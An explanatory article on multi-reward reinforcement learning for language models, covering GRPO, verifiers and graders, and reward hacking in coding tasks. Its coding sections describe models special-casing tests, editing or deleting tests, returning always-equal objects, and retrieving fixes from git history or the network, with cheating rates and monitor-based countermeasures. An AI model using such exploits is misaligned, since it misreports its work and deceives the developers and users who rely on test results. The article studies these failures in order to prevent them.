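# Training language models with several specialised rewards: code quality, reasoning and policy compliance

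## How reinforcement learning turns rewards into behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models use this method to make a model better at tasks such as writing programs that run, solving mathematical problems, and following a company's rules about what the model may help with. A response is the complete output that receives a reward, including any use of tools along the way. Developers now commonly use several rewards to train one model, and much of the difficulty lies in how those rewards affect each other.

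Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and then usually train it on example responses written by people or other models. Both stages need text for the model to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes. It therefore suits tasks where a good result is easier to recognise than to write.

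### The training loop

Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt, such as a request for a function that sorts dates. The model writes several responses, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A scoring system gives each response a numerical score. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT's models similarly. The loop runs many times. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which documents a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the first training run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question.

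A score of 1 carries little information by itself. If the model passes the tests every time, one more pass is no news, while a pass on a problem it usually fails is worth learning from. The update therefore needs a baseline. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets one from a second network, typically about as large as the model, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the second network and used the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. This is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" in both names is the technical word for the model in training and has nothing to do with written policies on conduct.)

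GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the group spread around their mean. Suppose a test suite scores four responses to one coding request, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and two of them pass. The mean is 0.5, and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update raises the probability of the two responses that passed and lowers that of the two that failed.

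| Test scores of the four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

When all four responses get the same score, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whether all four passed or all four failed. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general version of this in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With pass-or-fail rewards, if k of G responses pass, the size of the GRPO update scales with the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. The update is therefore largest when half the responses pass and zero when all pass or all fail.

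Groups in which every response gets the same reward provide no training signal, and they are common. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in a mathematics dataset called Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimated that they make up 44% of groups at a conventional group size of eight. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a method that discards these groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. With any reward, a property that nearly every response has, or that almost none has, produces very little training signal, even if the developer considers it important.

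Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested part of the formula. It gives a lone success among failures a large advantage (+1.73 in the table), and more generally gives more weight to prompts whose scores barely vary. Some developers therefore omit this step, in a variant known as Dr. GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, notes that omitting it gives less weight to questions the model nearly always gets wrong, where an occasional success may be just what the model should learn from.

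Dividing by the spread also makes the size of a single reward irrelevant. If the reward for a pass is 10 instead of 1, the mean and the spread both grow tenfold, so the advantages don't change. With a second reward, however, the relative sizes of the two matter.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage. If a program passes its tests and has a comment on every line, the update makes both the working code and the comments more likely. Over many groups, the effect on comments averages out if failing programs have just as many. If they have fewer, the model learns to comment more, although nobody meant to reward this. GRPO limits the damage from any one update by capping how much changing a response's probability can improve the training objective, and by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model.

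### Verifiers, reward models and graders

The loop works the same way whatever produces the score. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of reward into three kinds, and what can go wrong depends a good deal on which kind is used.

A verifier is a program that checks a response mechanically. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives two examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short script extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if it is 77. In the second, the model is asked for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier runs its code on three inputs with known outputs. The simplest reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, but some developers give partial credit in proportion to the tests passed.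 A verifier takes few resources to run and scores consistently, but it doesn't measure anything outside its check.

A reward model is a separate model trained on comparisons or ratings, made by people or by another model, to predict how good a response is. It is used for qualities such as helpfulness, which have no mechanical check. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier model had compared, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A reward model's score is an estimate, and the language model being trained will produce kinds of text that were missing from the reward model's training data.

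A grader is a language model that reads a response and scores it against written criteria, often a rubric made for that prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer by splitting a vague notion of quality into explicit items. A developer can also change a criterion by rewriting a sentence, without collecting new comparisons. But graders have biases, and Yang and colleagues list a preference for long responses among them.

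Graders are becoming more common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still uses rule-based verifiers and test cases where a task allows them, but no longer uses conventional reward models for other tasks. Instead, the model being trained does the grading, guided by rubrics, and receives further reinforcement learning to make it a better judge. DeepSeek calls this a "generative reward model", though it functions as a grader. Several other papers also use terms loosely, calling a language model with a rubric a "verifier".

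None of the three determines what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that even with a reliable check on the answer, the designer must still decide whether style, consistency or length should also count, and by how much.

### From human preferences to checkable answers

Reward models came first, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language models. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer, then used PPO to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. People preferred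 the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Early forms of training against known answers date from the same period. Lambert traces the approach through the STaR line of work and the TRICE method, which used correct answers to encourage step-by-step reasoning in 2022 and 2023. The current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, using roughly 30,000 prompts made up of mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6. *Tulu 3* also found that the verifiable reward worked better alone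 than with a reward model's score added.

OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, brought the method to the whole industry. DeepSeek published its rewards. The first version, R1-Zero, received an accuracy reward, based on answer checks and test cases, and a format reward for enclosing its chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) in the required tags. DeepSeek gave the two equal weight. During training, the share of problems the model solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

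### Why one reward stopped being enough

R1-Zero reasoned well but was unpleasant to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. Its rewards covered none of these problems. For the released R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This lowered accuracy slightly, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. DeepSeek also used the reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on preference scores risked reward hacking. R1 thus used several rewards for what a single preference score had been expected to cover three years earlier.

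Code has the same gap. Lambert's sample solution to the Fibonacci request passes its three tests and earns full reward, but it recomputes the same values so many times that it would effectively never finish for n = 100. A developer who wants fast code has to reward speed or write tests that a slow program fails.

In May 2025, when OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it wrote that the "set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" that comes out of training. Its list of what the signals should cover includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), and whether users like them. By 2026 such mixtures were common. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training with verifiable rewards on many kinds of task at once, then on software engineering,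 then on human feedback. DeepSeek-V4's developers applied different length penalties to the model's different reasoning modes.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, separate the primary reward, usually for a correct result, from auxiliary rewards for properties such as brevity or efficiency. That distinction runs through three families of reward:

- Rewards for code start from tests and add measures of readability, security and speed.
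- Rewards for reasoning start from a check on the final answer. Developers may add scores for individual steps, or a limit on length.
- Rewards for compliance score a response against written rules, such as what to refuse and what to help with. Here there is often no mechanical check at all, and the grader's reading of the rules is the reward.

### Reward hacking

Every one of these rewards stands in for something else. Tests stand in for working software, and a grader's verdict for actual compliance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how such a substitute fails. Let J be a model's average score under the reward used in training, and J* its average under the true aim. The reward is hackable if there are two possible models, A and B, such that

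J(A) < J(B) and J*(A) > J*(B)

so that the reward ranks B higher although A is better. Suppose model A writes correct functions for 60% of requests. Model B manages only 50%, but for another 30% it returns exactly the values the tests look for and nothing else of use. The tests give B an average of 0.8 and A an average of 0.6, and training on those tests pushes towards B.

A reward can sometimes leave out part of the true aim without harm. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse result above a better one. But if it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Their main theorem sets a stricter condition for the set of all possible behaviours, including random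 mixtures. A reward is then safe from such reversals only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true aim does, or if either the reward or the true aim is constant and so ranks all behaviours equally.

The theorem counts a trivial reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it covers all possible models, whereas a real training run visits only a few, so it is no reason for despair. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative. Whether training reaches the harmful cases has to be tested, and sometimes it does. In the experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, models trained against weak graders kept earning more reward while their scores from a separate reference panel of judges levelled off. Adding rewards can fix one weakness and create another. Yang and colleagues warn that each additional component gives the model something new to exploit,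 and that a single sparse reward is harder to hack because it offers fewer opportunities.

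## Rewarding code that works

The usual reward for code is 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The developer's work is in choosing a task, isolating the environment, running the model's code, running the tests on it and converting the results into a reward. A mistake at any of these steps changes what the model learns.

### From a task to a number

Short programming problems are the easiest case. The developer takes an exercise, such as "return true if the given year is a leap year", and a list of inputs with their correct outputs. The model writes a function. A script extracts the code from the response and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash or a destructive command can't damage anything outside. A test program calls the function on each input and compares the output with the correct one, under a time limit so that an endless loop counts as a failure. The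 script then converts the passes and failures into the reward.

Repairs to real software follow the same steps with much more machinery. A software project keeps its files and a record of past changes in a repository, which most projects manage with a program called git. Programmers propose changes through pull requests, and accepted pull requests make good raw material for tasks because each contains a working solution. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes how to turn pull requests into tasks. The models' developers first restore the repository to its state before the change. A language model then rewrites the pull request as an instruction that describes what to build but leaves out the solution. The task also needs a sandbox that can run the tests and a verifier to judge the result.

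The model being trained then works in the sandbox much as a programmer would, issuing commands and reading the output of each before the next, until it submits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, used about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task ran in its own container with no network connection. The reward was 1 if the test suite passed at the end and 0 otherwise.

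Isolating each test run protects the reward from accidents as well as cheating. For 158 SWE-bench tasks, *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) describes a clean reset of the repository before each run, no network access, a fixed seed for Python's hashing and a time limit on every test. The researchers excluded runs that produced no test output instead of scoring them, because an overloaded machine, rather than bad code, could be the cause. If a training system gives a run a 0 because the machine stalled, it discourages the model from writing that code, whether or not the code was good.

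Training environments can also be too uniform. In every K2-Horizon training run, the repository was in a folder called /workspace. When evaluators put it elsewhere, the model kept looking for /workspace. If the task did not state the location, the model needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%.

The last step produces one number for the whole response, although the fault may lie in a single line. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) combined test results with several other signals, including checks for syntax errors and likely bugs, and attached each signal to the code responsible for it where they could. Test results don't show which line is responsible, so they spread that reward evenly over the code and gave none to the surrounding prose. After training, their 1.5-billion-parameter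 model solved 65.3% of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, up from 46.0%. They did not test the parts of the method separately, so plain training on test results might have produced much of the gain.

### All the tests or a share of them

A suite of ten tests gives ten results, which have to be combined into a single reward for training. A pass-all reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A fraction-passed reward is 0.7 if seven of the ten pass. The choice matters most when full success is rare, because a pass-all reward then often gives every response in a group 0, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards.

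Suppose the task is to write a function that reads dates in ten formats, with one test per format. Four responses handle 0, 2, 5 and 7 of the formats. A reward for passing every test gives all four a 0, so the model learns nothing from them. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed gives them 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which moves the model towards programs that read more formats, until some handle all ten.

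Partial credit does worse on the leap-year exercise. Years divisible by four are leap years, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Suppose the ten tests are seven years not divisible by four, plus 1900, 2000 and 2024. A correct function passes all ten. One that checks only for divisibility by four gets 1900 wrong and passes nine. One that always answers "no" passes eight, and one that crashes passes none.

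| Task | Tests passed, out of ten | Advantages with pass-all | Advantages with fraction-passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date formats | 0, 2, 5, 7 | none | −1.30, −0.56, +0.56, +1.30 |
| Leap years | 10, 9, 8, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.82, +0.57, +0.32, −1.70 |

With the fraction-passed reward, the update makes three of the leap-year programs more likely, including the one that ignores its input. The pass-all reward makes only the correct one more likely. The two tasks differ in their test suites. Each date test checks a new part of the work, while most of the leap-year tests check the same easy part.

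Developers use both all-or-nothing rewards and partial credit. According to the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), the model's training scored repairs mainly by the verifier's outcome, but scored the construction of whole repositories by the share of unit tests passed (a unit test checks one small part of a program). This division seems sensible because a half-fixed bug is usually still a bug, whereas half of a large program may be real progress. If the reward required passing all of hundreds of tests, the model would hardly ever receive it.

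Results on hard tasks also tend to fall between complete success and complete failure. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran seven models five times on each of its expert-written engineering tasks and used hidden tests to give partial credit. Of 699 combinations of model and task, only 26 earned full credit on every run and only 14 earned zero on every run. Partial credit would provide a useful training signal on most such tasks, provided that the tests deserve equal weight.

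### Where tests mislead

The most familiar fault in test-based rewards is thin coverage, since a program can be right on every tested input and wrong on others. *SpecBench* (2026) measured this on systems software of 1,500 to 110,000 lines. Coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the gap between the two results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One supposed compiler had memorised the test inputs, but much of the gap arose because agents built features in isolation that did not work together. A reward based on the visible tests would have reinforced both failures.

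Tests can also reject valid solutions, which tends to happen when someone writes them with one solution in mind. If a test requires the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the instruction, a correct repair with different wording earns 0. Training then favours guessing what the test's author expected.

Some tasks are broken, for example because a package is missing or two tests contradict each other, and no honest solution can pass them. If every response fails, the model learns nothing under GRPO and the developer has wasted some computing time. But if one response in a group of four passes by cheating, it gets an advantage of +1.73. Because no honest response can pass, cheating is the only thing the model can learn from such a task.

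### Answers left in the environment

A repository's history can contain the fix that the model is supposed to write. The task starts from an old version of the project, but if the developer copied the full history, it includes later versions, and the model can display the fix with one command.

The fault is common in training environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found 60 environments that returned some form of the reference solution to the model. SWE-smith, a collection of tasks with artificially inserted bugs, left each bug as an uncommitted change, so git could show and undo it. The SWE-Gym and OpenSWE collections included the project's later history. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo collection, the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch. Models can also find solutions online. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from attempts that fetched material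 over the network.

Models find these answers during training. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models retrieved fixes from git history and copied the required functions from leftover build files. In one case involving the web framework Django, the model displayed the official fix, applied it to the function and checked the result. That response would have earned full reward, and the next update would have made the model more likely to search for fixes this way again.

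Two comparisons indicate roughly how much leaked answers raise scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing the later history. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant and its own model, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. With the history sealed and internet access restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The drop for Opus is much smaller than the share of fixes it retrieved, so it could evidently have solved many of those problems unaided. A reward that does not distinguish retrieved fixes from the model's own work reinforces retrieval even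 on problems the model could solve itself.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave eight models 20 tasks from large projects, including the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model had three runs, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the baseline. The sandbox was sealed so that the answers could not leak, but nearly every model tried to recover them anyway. The models searched the repository's history for the official fix, then git's object store, where removed changes can survive, and then the file system for a newer copy of the source code or for hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, and no model made one on two of the tasks. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

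Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked. The leaks reported for Avalon-M1 and Maco-RL make that plausible, but the study examined only finished models, and establishing the cause would require comparing models trained with and without leaks. Programmers also have honest reasons to read a project's history, so a search alone proves little. Gui faced this ambiguity on one task and treated scans of installed packages as ordinary engineering. The study reports patterns of behaviour but no rates, and it includes no GPT or Qwen models. Its firmest result is that a sealed environment stops the model from obtaining the answer, though the model may keep searching for it.

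### How models exploit tests, and how often

Looking up the fix produces working code, but other exploits only make the tests pass. A model can special-case the tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It can also edit or delete the tests, or make the program exit early with a signal that the test software treats as success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) documented two more elaborate tricks. In one, the program returns an object that compares as equal to anything the test checks it against. In the other, the program counts how many times the test has called it and changes its answer accordingly.

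In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers deliberately induced reward hacking. They trained a model on programming exercises from the website LeetCode and left a loophole that let the model define the function run_tests itself. Exploits included hardcoded answers, skipped checks and tests that matched a wrong solution. In the evaluation, the researchers replaced the function's name with one of eleven others to rule out that the model had merely picked up a habit of writing something called run_tests.

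*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluation group METR, describes models that exploited bugs in the group's scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them, so confusion about the task does not explain all such behaviour.

This tendency is hard to measure because a cheat and a real solution both pass the tests. Zhong and colleagues got round this by taking existing problems and making them impossible, changing the tests to contradict the description. For example, if the right answer for one input was 2, the altered test required 3. They told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass was a cheat. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected value. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the right test and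 added one that contradicted it.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repository tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short problems from LiveCodeBench. A year later, *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 348 of the conflicting repository tasks.

| Model | Cheating rate, conflicting repository tasks | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
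| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3 | 49% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | 28–30% | Liang and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18% | Liang and colleagues |

The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it looks, because Liang and colleagues stopped any run that reached 300 messages and counted it as honest. Among the runs that finished, Opus 4.7 cheated in 88%, Opus 4.8 in 60% and Fable 5 in 22%. The two Opus models therefore have nearly identical rates across all runs but differ widely among finished runs, and only Fable 5 looks good on both measures.

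A model's rate of cheating can also change with the context it is given. Liang and colleagues also let the models keep notes from ten earlier sessions in which updating an outdated test had been correct. With those notes, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the impossible tasks, up from 29%, while Fable 5 went from 18% to 19%. A single sentence can have a similar effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave models programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against cheating on it. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. It cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%) when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, which is a fair description of a test-based reward. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

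Shetty and Jain (2025) object that impossible tasks test whether models exploit bad specifications, not whether they exploit real work. This is a fair point about what the exploit rates mean, but their own findings are no more reassuring. On GSO, a set of realistic tasks in making existing code faster, they saw models attack the evaluation software instead of improving the code. Solvable tasks seem to produce lower exploit rates. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 0% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, rising to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained on answer checks and format alone.

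Not all recent models have low rates of cheating. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete, measured in human working time, ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating. A developer who trains on test results has the same difficulty interpreting a rising reward, which could come from better code or more cheating.

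### Countermeasures and their costs

Hiding the tests is the most effective single step against cheating. When Zhong and colleagues did so, successful cheating on the impossible repository tasks fell almost to zero. Performance on the original, solvable tasks also fell, because the model could no longer read the tests to find its mistakes. Letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed raised honest passes from 80% to 83%, averaged over the models, but also raised cheating from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests also requires keeping their details out of the feedback. *Avalon-M1* reports that SWE-rebench V2 returned the name and result of every hidden test after each failed submission.

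When tests cover too little of the code's behaviour, a language model can easily write many more cases than a project's programmers did, but some will be wrong. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter repository tests to make tasks impossible, but 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones failed to do so. They caught these failures by running each test against the original solution and against unchanged code. The same check works for ordinary generated tests, which should pass with the reference solution and fail without it. However, it requires a reference solution and will not catch a test that fits that solution so closely that it rejects other valid ones.

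A developer can protect the test files by making them read-only and restoring the originals before scoring. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this restored the honest performance that was lost when the tests were hidden. It reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not reduce special-casing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which only the submitted change moves to a fresh environment for scoring, so that nothing else the model did to its sandbox can affect the result. This requires a second environment for every response. Protecting the tests also prevents the model from updating outdated ones, which real programmers often have to do.

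Deleting the labels that point to later versions of a repository leaves those versions in storage, where a model that knows or finds the identifier can still open them. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes purging the stored data as well, then checking that nothing later than the starting point remains and cancelling the run if something does. The check cancelled 12 runs, but an audit found five more in which the model had drawn on earlier history that touched the same files, which the researchers could not remove without changing the task. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes the simpler method of deleting the whole history and starting a new one with a single entry. This prevents the leak completely, but the model gets no practice in reading a project's history, which programmers have good reasons to do.

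Blocking network access involves a similar trade-off, because it stops a model from downloading the fix but also from installing packages or reading documentation. *Avalon-M1* describes a compromise in which rules allow or block individual sites and types of request, and become stricter before the model runs its first command. Blocking the network doesn't prevent tampering inside the sandbox. The logs behind *What Broke & Why* include attempts to lock files so that they can't be changed again, which could disable the environment or rig the scoring.

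To confirm that a task is solvable, developers first run the reference solution in the finished environment. If it fails, the task is broken. Where there is no reference solution, they check the model's past attempts, and the training described in the Sage report dropped some tasks that no attempt had solved. This takes little compute and removes many broken tasks, but it also removes valid tasks that are too hard for the current model and may be worth keeping for later. The Beam report describes a method that takes more compute, in which model-based judges examine groups of attempts with no successes and decide whether the cause was difficulty, vague requirements, a broken environment or faulty scoring.

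Beam's developers also had a judge read every submission that passed the tests, and gave no reward to those it classified as hacks. Results from *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for such cheating, support this approach. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra held-out tests improved detection very little. Cheating is harder to detect in repository tasks, where the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught only 42–65% of cheats, compared with 86–89% on short problems. A judge can also mistake legitimate code for a hack, and once its verdict sets the reward, the model could learn to exploit the judge as well as the tests.

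Finally, a developer can let the model stop and flag a task for human attention. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repository tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with slightly worse results on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. During training, however, a test-based reward discourages flagging, because a response that correctly reports a faulty test earns 0, the same as a failed attempt, while a cheat earns 1. The developer would have to reward correct reports, which would require knowing which tasks are broken.

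## Rewarding code that is well written, secure and fast

Maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, may reject code that passes its tests. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, all widely used Python projects, to review 296 pull requests that AI models had written for SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they did not know whether a model or a person had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimates that they would refuse roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

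Reviewers rejected some of the code for poor style or needless length. They rejected other code because it broke something else in the project or did not fix the reported problem, so better tests would have closed part of the gap. Each model had only one attempt and could not respond to the review as a programmer would. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Reviewers are even warier when they know that a model wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked respondents about human and AI revisions that had passed the automated checks. For refactoring, which tidies code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI revision than the human one without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. METR's reviewers didn't know whether a model had written the code, so this wariness can't explain METR's result.

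More recent models have a bigger problem with security than with style. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark built by more than 20 maintainers, who defined what they would merge into their own projects. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran the leading models of October 2026 on it. Counting quality as well as correctness lowered their scores by only 1.3 to 7.6 percentage points, though the quality scores came from a grader. On SusVibes, a benchmark for security in real repositories, the same models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests. Stronger models also wrote code that was hardly faster than weaker models' code. Developers would probably gain more from adding security and speed to a test-based reward than from adding style.

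### Compilers, linters and complexity measures

The simplest check uses a compiler or parser to test whether the code is valid in its language, and gives a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Any valid program gets a 1, including an empty one. Current models rarely make syntax errors in short programs, so most groups of responses would get equal rewards and the model would learn nothing from them.

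A linter also reads code without running it, but reports breaches of a long list of rules, such as an unused variable, an undefined name or an overlong line. The linter Pylint turns its findings into a score out of ten, and a developer can also subtract a fixed penalty for each finding. The easiest way to avoid findings is to write less code. Kadam recounts that in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), a model trained on quality scores alone learned to produce empty code or only comments. The paper's method therefore combines those scores with functional tests. Most linters also let a programmer switch off a rule with a comment, which a training run should disallow.

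Linter findings carry some information about correctness, since a program that uses an undefined name will usually crash. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one reward at a time. A reward for passing tests raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 88.4% to 91.5%, while a reward based on Pylint lowered it to 85.4%. Ouyang and colleagues judged the Pylint reward the better choice overall for the other three models, and it cut training time by up to half because the generated code did not have to be run. Some of the gains were tiny, such as Seed-Coder's improvement of one HumanEval problem under the Pylint reward. The experiment measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether the code became easier to read.

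Complexity measures are meant to quantify readability. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function, so each "if" or loop adds one, and cognitive complexity adds more when these are nested. The reward would typically favour a low average per function. A model can lower that average by splitting one function into many tiny ones, but the reader then has to jump between them to follow the logic.

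The evidence that these numbers track readability is mixed. Kadam's review cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code, in which cognitive complexity correlated with the time people needed to understand the code but not consistently with whether they understood it correctly. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, complexity measures added little information once the researchers controlled for size. Rewarding low complexity may therefore do little more than reward short functions.

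### Security scanners

A static security scanner searches code for patterns that often lead to vulnerabilities. Bandit, a scanner for Python, flags patterns such as calls that run text as code and weak encryption. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) penalises Bandit's findings, so a program with serious findings gets a lower reward than a clean one even if both pass the tests.

Scanners are poor at distinguishing safe code from unsafe code. According to Kadam's review, Bandit flagged 28–46% of a set of generated programs, while another scanner, CodeQL, flagged only 9–17% of the same programs. CodeQL detected 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. A model can pass a scanner by replacing a flagged call with an equally dangerous one that no rule covers, or by dropping the feature that needed the call. In one user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL.

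Kadam also compared 29 published techniques for secure code with a simple baseline, best-of-n, on one model, Gemma 4 31B. In best-of-n, the model writes several programs and a script keeps the one with the best test and scanner results. Of the 29 techniques, 23 produced fewer scanner findings than best-of-n, but only six produced a larger share of programs that were both working and secure. The benchmark measured that share by running security tests on the programs instead of scanning their code. Such tests make a much better reward than scanner findings, although an expert has to write them for each task.

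*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) aims to work without such tests. Its method, SecCoderX, uses a reward model that labels each program secure or vulnerable. Because empty code would always count as secure, two further rewards favour programs close in length and structure to what the model wrote before this training. A final term gives the full security reward only if the program keeps that structure, and lowers the score of programs that are secure but unusable. However, this also rewards the model for keeping the original structure when the original program was wrong.

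### Running time

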